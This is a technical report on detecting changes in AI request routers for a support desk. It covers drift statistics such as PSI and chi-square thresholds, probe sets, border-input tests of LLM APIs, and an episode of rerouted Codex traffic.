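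Scores do not always give such a warning. In the earlier example, where every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the desk's share grows to 11.9% on the same day. The share and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance then both exceed their 1% limits by a factor of about 2.4, so neither warns earlier than the other. Score monitoring can also cause needless alarms. If a new version of the scoring model uses a different scale and the operators move the cut-off to match, the distance may be very large even though no request changes route.

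The method needs categories with a natural order, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, so it suits scores but not queues such as billing, sales and repairs. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring library, describes a related detector that tests whether a model's uncertainty about its inputs has changed. A simple version for a router is to count the cases that score just above or below the cut-off.

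### The origin of the 0.1 and 0.25 cut-offs

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means a distribution is stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 means a moderate change, and one above 0.25 means a large change. The convention comes from consumer lending, where banks use models called scorecards to predict which borrowers will default. Banks regularly check whether current applicants resemble the people whose data they used to build the model. They can check this immediately, but must wait a year or so to find out who defaulted.

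In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) found no earlier use of the name "population stability index" and its cut-offs than Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Lewis gave the cut-offs in an example, without linking them to a particular size of shift or to sampling noise. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) identifies the formula with the Jeffreys divergence, which statisticians have known since the 1940s.

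The cut-offs have since spread well beyond banking. Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index*, a page for users of its machine-learning tools, gives 0.1 and 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.1 and 0.2. Evidently AI's *Data drift parameters*, which documents a monitoring tool, lists a default PSI threshold of 0.1.

For the support desk, these thresholds are far too high. The rise from 10% to 15% gives a PSI of 0.023, which counts as stable, although it increases the staff's workload by half. The share would have to reach about 21% to pass 0.1 and about 29% to pass 0.25. Falls are no easier to detect. If the router stopped escalating nine tenths of the requests it escalates now, 900 customers a day would get the assistant instead of a person, but the PSI would be 0.22, which counts as a moderate change.

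Part of the mismatch comes from applying the convention to routes. Banks usually compute PSI on ten score groups of equal size, while the desk has two routes, one much smaller than the other. If all the desk's scores rise by a third of a standard deviation, PSI is about 0.1 on ten score groups but only about 0.04 on the two routes.

Merging categories can lower PSI but never raise it. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an extreme example with ten groups that each held 10% of customers and now alternately hold 5% and 15%. PSI is 0.275, but it drops to zero if the bank merges each pair of neighbours, because each merged group holds 20% both before and after the change. An operator who combines several queues before computing PSI can hide a change in the same way.

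### How much PSI varies by chance

A threshold based on sampling noise requires knowing how PSI behaves when nothing has changed. Bilal Yurdakul worked this out with Joshua Naranjo, the supervisor of the doctoral thesis *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018). With n recent cases, m baseline cases and K routes, PSI is approximately

(1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

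The degrees of freedom are the number of shares that can vary freely. Since the shares add up to one, K − 1 of them determine the last. With two routes there is one degree of freedom, and a chi-square variable then exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. The desk has 10,000 new cases a day and a baseline of 30 days, or 300,000 cases, so the 1% critical value is

(1/10,000 + 1/300,000) × 6.63 ≈ 0.0007.

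The desk passes this value when it escalates about 1,080 requests in a day. The PSI of 0.023 is more than 30 times the critical value, so chance does not plausibly explain the rise. The conventional cut-off of 0.1 is almost 150 times the critical value.

The same cut-off is too low for small samples. For a segment of 50 requests a day, the formula implies that noise alone pushes PSI above 0.1 about 2.5% of the time, but the formula is only approximate for so few requests. The exact figure is about 4%, because PSI exceeds 0.1 whenever the router escalates at most one of the 50 requests or at least 11. An operator who applied the cut-off to 100 such segments would get several false alarms a day.

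Simulations by banking researchers show the same pattern. Du Pisanie and Visagie drew a million samples at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to a million customers, from an unchanged population. With customers split into ten equal groups, PSI never exceeded 0.1. Potgieter and colleagues simulated smaller samples, also with no change in the population. With 50 customers in ten groups, PSI exceeded 0.25 in 23.6% of samples, compared with 2.3% when they used five groups.

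Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real change with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten groups, the measured PSI passed 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 customers, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. The larger samples were more accurate, because a good measurement of 0.1 should be below 0.25, but Potgieter and colleagues count their result as a failure to detect the change. Whether a true PSI of 0.1 deserves an alarm depends on the consequences of the change, which are not part of the convention or the simulation.

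### Significant changes and important ones

Replacing the conventional cut-offs with critical values creates a different problem, because in large samples even trivial changes are statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a difference at least this large has a 0.15% probability of arising by chance, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of it.

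One solution is to use a measure of change that does not depend on the number of cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues divide each difference in share by √(b(1 − b)), average the results with the baseline shares as weights, and suggest treating values above 0.1 as important. The bank's change scores 0.01, while the support desk's rise to 15% scores 0.17. The desk would pass 0.1 at a share of 13%. This measure suits the desk better than the PSI convention, but the 0.1 threshold is also a rule of thumb, which the researchers chose by looking at simulated credit data.

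Potgieter and colleagues prefer to test whether any share has moved by more than a tolerated amount. For example, if a route's usual share is 10% and the desk tolerates a change of one percentage point, it can raise an alarm when the measured share goes above about 11.5% or below about 8.5%. The extra half point allows for noise, so a true change of exactly one point causes an alarm only about 5% of the time. Operators can explain this threshold to colleagues in terms of daily requests.

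The tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues recommend in practice is less convincing, because it shrinks as data accumulate and so no longer reflects how much change the desk can accept. They set it as a multiple of the sampling noise, with a factor of 0.7 in their banking examples. With that factor, the desk would tolerate a change of 0.2 percentage points, or 21 requests a day, and four times as much traffic would halve the tolerated change in the share. They need to tie the tolerance to noise because their approximation holds only for small shifts, but with two routes an operator can calculate the probabilities directly for any tolerance.

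Burakov and Sudjianto instead attach a margin of error to PSI, and advise checking that the resulting interval excludes zero before acting on an alarm. For the desk, their formula gives 0.023 ± 0.003, which is clearly above zero and below 0.1. With two routes, the check amounts to an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. With more routes it raises far too many false alarms, because PSI cannot be negative and noise in each route's share pushes it upwards. The chi-square formula implies that with ten routes, each with plenty of traffic, the interval would exclude zero about 92% of the time when nothing has changed. The chi-square critical value is therefore safer for more than two routes.

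One drift measure can seem less prone to false alarms than another only because its threshold is higher. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked whether eBay's software divided users evenly among 100 groups. On 306 experiments without a fault, the standard chi-square test raised 31 alarms and a test based on PSI raised none. The expected share of each group was exactly 1%, so the baseline had no sampling noise. But the PSI test allowed for a baseline sample as large as the new one, which doubled its threshold. The higher threshold is enough to explain the lack of false alarms.

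### The "cry wolf" experiment

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested how often five common detectors raise false alarms when they run every day. The test data came from a public dataset that describes about 30,000 people by 14 features, such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh compared a random batch of the data with the full dataset, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each test five times with different random draws.

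PSI, with ten groups per feature and a cut-off of 0.2, raised far more false alarms in small batches than any other detector.

| Cases per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |

With 300 or more cases a day, there were none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never averaged more than 0.4 alarm days. Two methods that compare all features at once, maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference, averaged at most 0.6. The fifth detector, a classifier trained to distinguish new data from old, had three alarm days with batches of 50 and almost none with larger batches.

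Singh then made the people in the batches gradually older. For a shift of 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and PSI on 84%. Maximum mean discrepancy never raised one, so its low number of false alarms does little to make it useful.

The experiment confirms that a fixed PSI cut-off is unusable in small batches, but its details are less reliable. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it for every detector and batch size. The paper gives the corrected level as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The tables also contain no detection rates with the correction, so they do not support the claim that it made the detectors less sensitive.

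The counts are probably identical because the correction was active in both cases. Singh used Seldon's library, which combines the results for separate features with either a Bonferroni correction or a similar one. Without a correction, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about half of all days, not on 0.4 days out of 30. The two methods that compare all features at once run only one test a day, so they don't need this correction.

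PSI also produced more alarm days than the chi-square formula predicts. If each feature had ten well-filled groups and an alarm on any feature counted, the formula would give about seven alarm days with batches of 100 and fewer than one with batches of 150. The experiment had 29 and 12.2, respectively. Rare values probably explain much of the excess, because nearly empty groups inflate PSI.

Singh's advice to use PSI only above about 200 cases therefore applies to this dataset and cut-off, not to routers in general. With the support desk's two routes and the same cut-off of 0.2, a segment of 50 requests would cause a false alarm on only about one day in 180. For the desk as a whole, with 10,000 requests a day, the main danger is that the cut-off misses real changes.

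### Choosing the window

For each comparison, the operators compute the share over a window of recent traffic. A longer window contains more cases, so the computed share is less noisy. The table shows how much the desk's share must change from the baseline of 300,000 requests for the change to be significant at the 1% level.

| Window | Requests | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 400 | 3.9 points |
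| One day | 10,000 | 0.8 points |
| One week | 70,000 | 0.3 points |
| Four weeks | 280,000 | 0.2 points |

The baseline also contains noise, so even an endless window could not reveal a change smaller than about 0.14 points.

Long windows are slower to react to large changes because they mix new cases with old ones. If the share jumps to 12% today, a daily window shows the full two-point rise, while a weekly window shows less than 0.3 points and stays within its limit until tomorrow. A lasting rise to 10.4% would usually pass the weekly limit after a full week, but only occasionally the daily one. Operators can run both windows, although each additional check makes a false alarm more likely.

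Windows of fixed length contain few cases in quiet periods. Burakov and Sudjianto computed a weekly PSI for loan applications and found a spike in April 2020. Lending had collapsed during the pandemic lockdown, and one week had only 82 applications. From May onwards PSI was lower but stayed elevated, which is better evidence of a real change. An operator can avoid such spikes by using windows with a fixed number of cases, but these take longer to fill in quiet periods.

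The choice of reference matters as much as the length of the window. Google Cloud's *Monitor features* describes a service that compares each snapshot of the data with the previous one. For categorical data, it measures the largest change in any one category's share, with a default threshold of 0.3. If the desk logged its routes this way, a route with a 10% share would have to reach 40% between two snapshots to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold would still miss slow drift. A share rising by 0.1 percentage points a day would go from 10% to 15% in 50 days, but the change between consecutive days would always be smaller than the noise. Measured against a fixed baseline, the same drift would become significant after about eight days.

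### Weekly cycles

Many services receive different requests at weekends. Suppose the desk escalates 10.8% of requests on weekdays and 8% at weekends. If every day is equally busy, the weekly average is 10%. A monitor that compares each day with this overall baseline would raise an alarm on nearly every weekend day and about half of weekdays. It would also miss a fault that raised Sunday's share from 8% to 10%, because 10% matches the baseline.

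Comparing Sundays with Sundays solves both problems and reduces precision only slightly. Four baseline Sundays contain 40,000 requests, and the smallest significant change in a day's share is still about 0.8 points. Windows of whole weeks also remove the weekly cycle, but they take longer to show a change. Neither method accounts for yearly patterns, such as the refund questions after Christmas, if the baseline covers only one month.

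Even days of the same type differ by more than sampling noise, because of product releases, outages or the weather. If the underlying share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a threshold that allows only for sampling noise at the 1% level will cause a false alarm on about one day in six. Operators can check by comparing the spread of daily shares in the baseline with the 0.3 points that sampling noise alone would produce. If the baseline spread is larger, they should base the threshold on that spread.

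### Requests, users and sessions

A share can count requests, sessions or users. The share of requests shows how much work the staff receive. The share of users shows how many people are affected, and it can be far higher than the share of requests, as it was in Anthropic's misrouting incident.

The share of requests escalated and the share of users escalated can also move separately. If one business customer's faulty script sends 500 extra requests in a day and the router escalates them all, the share of requests rises from 10% to 14.3%, but the share of users hardly changes. The share of users can also rise while the share of requests stays at 10%. Suppose the operators count a user as escalated if at least one of the user's requests went to a person, and the router escalates each request with an independent probability of 10%. The share of users is then 19% if everybody sends two requests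 and 27% if everybody sends three. Operators who monitor the share of users therefore also need to monitor the number of requests per user.

The unit also affects how much information the data contain. All the noise calculations above assume that requests are independent, but requests in one session usually concern the same problem and tend to take the same route. When sessions have equal length, dependence multiplies the variance of the share by

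1 + (requests per session − 1) × correlation,

where the correlation is 0 if the routes within a session are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With five requests per session and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The desk's 10,000 daily requests then contain only as much information as about 3,300 independent ones. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from 30 to 52, and the smallest significant change grows from 0.8 to about 1.4 points. If the operators ignore this and keep the old threshold, they will get a false alarm on about one day in seven instead of one in 100.

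The loss is greater when sessions vary in length. If half the sessions have one request and half have nine, the average is still five, but the factor rises to 4.6, and the 10,000 requests give only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to count only the first request of each session. This leaves 2,000 nearly independent cases a day, but it misses any change that affects only later messages. Simulation keeps all the data. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find the critical value of any measure by drawing many artificial samples from the baseline shares, computing the measure for each, and taking the value that only 1% of the samples exceed. Their version draws cases independently. The desk's operators should instead draw whole sessions from the baseline logs until they have a day's worth of requests, which preserves both the dependence between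 requests in a session and the unequal session lengths. If the same customers often return in new sessions with the same problem, drawing whole customers is better still.

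## Testing the router itself with fixed inputs

A probe set is a fixed collection of inputs that operators send through the router repeatedly, recording the route each time. Because the inputs stay the same, a new route means that the router has changed, whereas a threshold on live traffic cannot show by itself whether the customers or the router changed. The support desk could build a probe set by copying 500 random requests from the baseline period, about 50 of which the router would send to the staff. The operators would run all 500 through the router every night and compare each route with the stored one.

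The inputs have to be the same in every respect, including any values the router reads besides the text of a request, such as the customer's account history or the length of the queue. Operators need to freeze those values too. They should insert the probes where customers' messages enter the system, because probes sent straight to the classifier would bypass any ticket software that truncates long messages. A cache can hide a change by returning the route it stored for the same text last week. The software also has to remove the probes after the router has chosen a route, so that staff don't answer them.

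### The disagreement rate

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating whole AI deployments, define a statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g₀(x) ≠ g₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random from the traffic, and g₀(x) and g₁(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions assign to it, such as answering or escalating. D is the disagreement rate. If five of the desk's 500 probes change route, the estimate of D is 1%.

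The idea is older than language-model routers. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues called the share of cases on which two successive classifiers disagree "churn". In their example, a classifier with 90% accuracy is followed by one with 91%. Churn is 1% if the new version only corrects old mistakes, but 19% if the two versions never make the same mistake. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) expresses churn as a fraction of a finite sample, which is what a probe set measures.

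Equal route shares can hide disagreement in the same way. If two versions of the desk's router both escalate 10% of requests, D can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. In the earlier example, where 50 difficult and 50 trivial requests swap routes, D is 1%.

The direction of the flips also matters, because flips towards the staff minus flips away from them give the change in the share that the new rule would cause on the probes' mix of requests. Probes from the baseline would therefore show the desk's earlier update for technical requests as a fall of 2.5 points, although it causes a fall of 5 points on the new traffic. Operators who label each probe with its kind of request can calculate both figures.

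Operators can measure D without knowing the right route for each request, so they can use as many requests as they like. Cormier and colleagues describe running two classifiers on a billion unlabelled examples and collecting the cases where they differ. The desk could do the same before a planned update by sending yesterday's 10,000 requests through both versions. Probe sets are more useful for unannounced changes, or when a vendor runs the router and the old version is no longer available. Abbas and colleagues stress that a D above zero is not itself a failure, since an update may improve the routing. Operators need to check the outcomes separately to find out whether the flips did harm.

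### How many flips prove a change

A deterministic router, such as a handwritten rule, always sends the same input to the same route. If one probe changes route, something between the entry point and the route has changed, so a single change is enough to trigger re-evaluation. Sampling noise cannot cause a false alarm, but the probe set may contain none of the inputs that the change affects. If a fraction D of inputs change route, n random probes all miss the change with probability (1 − D)ⁿ.

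| Inputs that change route | Missed by 100 probes | Missed by 500 probes | Missed by 2,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 37% | 1.8% |

If none of 500 probes flips, the operators can be 95% confident that D is below about 0.6%, which still allows for 60 changed routes a day. Repeating the same probes does not improve this figure, because a deterministic router will give the same results every day unless it changes again. Monitoring live traffic, by contrast, tests new requests each day. Operators can improve the coverage of a fixed set only by adding probes. Choosing some of these by type helps, because changes often affect one type of request. For example, if the truncation fault affects only very long messages, and these make up 0.5% of traffic, a random set of 500 has an 8% chance of containing none,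 so operators could add 20 such messages to make sure they are tested.

Many routers are not deterministic. A language model that chooses a route may sample its answer at random, and even without sampling its scores vary slightly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, where other requests can affect the calculation, and that successive requests may run on different hardware. Operators must therefore run the unchanged router on the probes at least twice to learn how often its choices differ between runs. These runs should cover busy and quiet hours, since batch size depends on the load. In similar laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues compared each original model with itself 1,000 times, mixing their test prompts with random requests to imitate real traffic.

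This noise makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose 20 of the desk's 500 probes are so close to the boundary that the router sends them either way with equal probability, while the other 480 always take the same route. Two runs of the unchanged router then disagree on about ten probes, a rate of 2%. To keep false alarms below 1% per check, the operators have to set the threshold at 16 flips. A change that moves 1% of the remaining inputs adds about five flips, and the monitor misses it 60% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a deterministic router.

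One remedy is to run the baseline version ten times and drop every probe that changes route. With only the 480 stable probes, the threshold returns to one flip and the risk of missing the change falls to 0.8%. In practice, some probes will be only slightly unstable. A probe that takes the unusual route 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of taking its usual route in all ten runs, so the operators should measure the disagreement rate again after dropping the probes that changed route.

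*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) points out that retraining a neural network can change its predictions even if nothing else changes, and that two different versions should be expected to differ by at least as much as two retrains of the same version. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) illustrates this with five image classifiers trained independently in the same way. All were about 76% accurate, but they often disagreed about individual images. If the desk retrains its router on new data and 3% of the probes flip, the operators cannot attribute the flips to the new data until they have also retrained on the old data and counted how many probes flip. If that is also 3%, the new data may have had little effect.

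### Border inputs

Unstable probes give noisy measurements, but they can also be the most sensitive to change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensitivity in Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting changes in a language model from its answers alone.

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then chooses one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the highest-scoring token. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by d, the higher-scoring one is chosen with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)) at temperature T. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

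Suppose a tiny change in the model raises one token's score by 0.01 relative to the other. The table compares the effect on a border input and on an ordinary input, where the leading token's margin falls from 1 to 0.99.

| Temperature | Border input, probability of the raised token | Ordinary input, probability of the leading token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 72.9% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.995% |
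| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the change is almost invisible in the answers to both the border input and the ordinary input. At 0.001, a handful of answers to the border input is enough to detect it, but the answer to the ordinary input stays the same.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this for small changes in general. The power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the shift in the output probabilities with the randomness of sampling. For two tokens, its square reduces to

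p(1 − p) × s² / T²,

where p is the probability of one token and s is how fast the difference in scores moves as the model's parameters change. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. The researchers call this sharp split a phase transition. At very low temperatures, a small change is either very easy to detect or practically impossible to detect, depending on whether the input is tied.

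Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores and the calculation varies slightly from run to run, so a simple search can find them. Chauvin and colleagues send very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. The search misses a quarter of tied prompts because they give the same answer all three times. A fourth attempt would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of all prompts were tied. They then sample each border input 50 times to record its normal answers, and later checks use five border inputs with three samples each.

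With so few samples, raising an alarm whenever an answer appears in only one of the two sets would cause too many false alarms to be useful, even though such an answer is enough in theory. An unchanged, evenly tied input gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such inputs would do so in 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation distance over the five inputs in their experiments, which allows a higher threshold.

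The tests of B3IT used altered versions of nine small open models, with changes as slight as a single step of further training. A method's score is how often it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, and guessing would score 0.5. B3IT scored 0.90, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best alternative that also uses only the models' answers cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much comes from this comparison.

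The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, covering 78 models from 34 providers. Using 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints, and on 78% after a longer search that included reasoning models. This study covered only cheap endpoints and did not test whether border inputs catch real changes.

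In a smaller trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Two other changes may have had a similar cause. In a router, a redirection like Together AI's would be a rule change.

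### Probes near a router's cut-off

Chauvin and colleagues studied language models, but their reasoning should also apply to requests that score close to a router's cut-off. Suppose all the desk's scores rise by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The share of requests above the cut-off grows from 10% to about 10.18%, or 18 more requests a day, and 500 random probes would miss the change 41% of the time. If the operators instead choose 50 logged requests with scores within 0.05 standard deviations of the cut-off, about a tenth of them will be routed differently, and the risk of missing the change falls to 0.5%.

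Operators who can read the router's scores have an even more sensitive test. If the scoring is deterministic, a change in any probe's score proves that the router has changed, even if every probe still takes the same route. They still need to check the routes, because moving the cut-off doesn't change the scores. If a vendor's router shows only the route, they would have to search for requests near the cut-off, for example by editing a request in small steps until its route changes.

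However, border probes also react to harmless changes. In the example, five of the 50 border probes flip, which suggests a disagreement rate of 10%, while the true rate for the traffic is 0.18%. The 18 affected requests were all borderline, so it may matter little which model answers them. Re-evaluating the router after every such flip would take up most of an operator's time. Border probes are useful for detecting a change, but estimating its size requires random probes.

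Border probes can also miss large changes. If a new rule sends every message with the word "lawyer" to the staff, many of the affected requests will have had scores far below the cut-off. The cut-off may also be a poor guide to which requests will change route after retraining. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), disagreement between two trained versions of a model predicted later flips better than one model's uncertainty did on all eight held-out datasets. The data came from chemistry, so the result may not carry over to routers, but a desk that retrains often could test it by training one extra version and adding the requests on which the two versions disagree to its probe set.

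### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

The largest field trial of fixed inputs used even less text, the single letter "x". For *Log Probability Tracking*, Chauvin and colleagues sent it every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. Some providers return the log probabilities of a model's most likely tokens, and they recorded these values for the first token of each answer. They collected over 1.7 million responses in more than four months, though they did not track every endpoint for the whole time.

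Some endpoints varied much more than others, so a common threshold would have caused many false alarms on the noisy ones. The researchers compared the average values over 24 responses with those over the previous 24. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average, calculated from 100 earlier comparisons. The difference also had to exceed 1.0, which corresponds to a typical token's probability rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7.

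The alarm rule's threshold of twelve standard deviations can be easier to reach by chance than it sounds. Each hourly comparison shares nearly all its data with the one before, so a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred independent ones, and the estimated standard deviation can be far too small. The rule also ignores small changes by design. The method could detect a single step of further training in the laboratory, but that result doesn't show how sensitive the rule is in the field. Like any comparison of adjacent periods, the rule can also miss slow drift.

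It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so there were probably fewer than 37 separate events. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without a record of the true changes, the researchers cannot calculate the false alarm rate or the share of changes the monitor missed. If the support desk keeps a log of its own updates, it can check each alarm against the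 log and make a small deliberate change to test whether the monitor detects it.

### Codex and the model field

In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for GPT-5.3-Codex but got answers from the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's safety classifiers had flagged their traffic as possible cyberattack work. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user reported noticing on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user then turned on detailed logging, and the model field of a response showed GPT-5.2.

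Four days later, OpenAI changed the Codex software to make this comparison automatically. The program warns the user when the server reports a different model from the one requested, including when the model changes partway through an answer (Matin, 2026, *codex-api*). OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

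Probes might not have revealed this rerouting. OpenAI said at the time that its checks applied to whole accounts and that it planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead. The same harmless prompt could therefore reach GPT-5.3-Codex from a clean test account and GPT-5.2 from a flagged one. A log of which model answered each live request would have shown the switch immediately.

Such a log should include errors as well as model names. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a blocked API request returns an error instead of another model's answer. If enough traffic looks suspicious, OpenAI may also suspend access for the whole organisation, unless the customer labels requests by end user. Test requests near the safeguard's boundary could therefore lead to a suspension.

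Test results also need a log of which model handled each input. The blog post *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's score on one debugging suite fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned in July. Only three of the twelve tasks had reached the model, and the benchmark scored every rerouted task as zero. The inputs were fixed, but without a record of the routes, the drop looked like a decline in the model itself.

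### Changes that a probe set misses

Probes copied from the baseline cannot show how the router handles questions about a product launched last week, because they contain none. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of probes and a fresh one. New probes have no baseline route, so someone has to decide where each should go before operators can tell whether the router handles it well. The permanent set should stay unchanged, because replacing its probes would make old and new disagreement rates hard to compare.

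A probe set also misses changes in outcomes. If the assistant gets worse at handling refunds, every refund probe still goes to the assistant and D remains zero. Abbas and colleagues note the same limitation in their statistic, which does not change when an answer's content changes but its outcome type stays the same. They advise also scoring the answers for correctness.

Faults that depend on load or session are harder to catch. A nightly test at 3 a.m. will miss a router that sends overflow to the assistant when the staff's queue fills up at midday. At the initial rate of 0.8% in Anthropic's misrouting incident, 500 suitable probes, each routed independently, would have had only a 1.8% chance of missing the fault. But the routing was sticky, meaning it tended to keep a session on the same server, so 500 probes in one session might all have reached a healthy server.

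The desk can reduce this risk by sending about 20 probes an hour throughout the day, each in a new session. Some faults appear only after several messages, so for a few probes the software should replay a whole conversation.

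## When a routing change is harmful

Route shares and probe sets can show that routing has changed, but not whether the change did harm. Another approach is to raise an alarm only when decisions get worse. The argument for this is that re-evaluation is expensive, many routing changes are harmless or even improvements, and operators can measure harm soon enough to act on it, so they should monitor the error rate and ignore the route shares.

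For the support desk, the error rate is the fraction of the assistant's answers that a competent person would judge unacceptable. Suppose it was 4% at the baseline, or 360 of the 9,000 requests the assistant handles each day. This is more than the 94 requests a day in the earlier example that needed a person and did not reach one, because it also counts simple questions that the assistant got wrong. Under the proposal, the operators would re-evaluate the router if the error rate rose to, say, 6%, regardless of any change in the share of escalations.

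### The cost of re-evaluation

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, study decisions that are costly to revise. One of their examples is Atlanta's police zone map, which groups 78 patrol areas into six zones. Changing the map means moving staff and command structures, and the city kept its December 2011 map until March 2019. Crime patterns changed constantly, so an alarm for every change would have been useless.

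A router is easier to revise, since the desk's operators can move the cut-off in a minute. Finding out whether they should takes much longer. If a re-evaluation takes five people three days, one false alarm a month uses 180 person-days a year. But not every alarm needs a full re-evaluation. Reading 50 requests or checking the log of recent updates may take an hour, and is often enough to resolve the alarm. The work involved is therefore a good reason to be strict about when a full re-evaluation starts, but a weaker reason to ignore signals that are quick to check.

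### Harmless changes

There is good evidence, including from routers inside language models, that routing can change a lot without doing measurable harm. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this routing changes when developers merge several specialised versions of a model into one, for example by averaging their parameters. The merged model's router chose a different set of experts from the specialised version's router in 26.5% to 54.3% of cases, depending on the model and the merging method.

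Wang and colleagues then restored the old routes and checked whether the merged model predicted the next token better. The size of the routing change predicted these gains no better than chance. Restoring the old routes did not reliably improve performance on multiple-choice questions. One reason is that different sets of experts often gave similar combined outputs, even though the swapped experts had little in common individually.

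The same kind of test did detect harm when the researchers deliberately disrupted the routing. After they scrambled the router in four layers of one model, restoring the original routes recovered 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points of accuracy. After they scrambled it in every layer, restoring the routes recovered 26.6 to 32.8 points. Scrambling a single layer gave no clear result. Each test used at most 256 questions, so it could easily have missed a loss of a point or two, and some of the merged models' new routes may be harmful.

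The support desk cannot count on the same redundancy, because an assistant and a human specialist differ more than two sets of experts inside one model do. But its operators can also compare old and new routes on the same cases. Suppose an update moves 100 requests a day from the staff to the assistant, which gets 40 of them wrong. The assistant's overall error rate rises only from 4% to 4.4%, and confirming such a small rise would take about 15,600 randomly chosen answers. If the operators still have the old version of the router, they can instead run it on the next day's requests and read all 100 that changed route.

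### A higher error rate and a worse decision

Zheng and colleagues test whether a different decision would now be better. Their method, RADAR, estimates how much worse the current decision is than the best available one under present conditions, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a tolerance. It first infers from the original decision how the decision-makers weighed their aims, such as fast response times against an even workload. It then finds the best decision for one half of the recent data and compares it with the current one on the other half, because using the same data for both steps would make the new decision look better than it is.

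One experiment involved dividing capacity, such as shelf space, among clothing, footwear and accessories, with pictures of items representing demand. A harmless shift replaced some types of clothing with others but left demand for each group unchanged. A harmful shift changed the best division but barely affected the cost of the old division. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 repetitions with the largest shifts.

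| What the test looks for | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| A better decision (RADAR) | 6% | 68% |
| A change in the average input | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the inputs | 100% | 66% |
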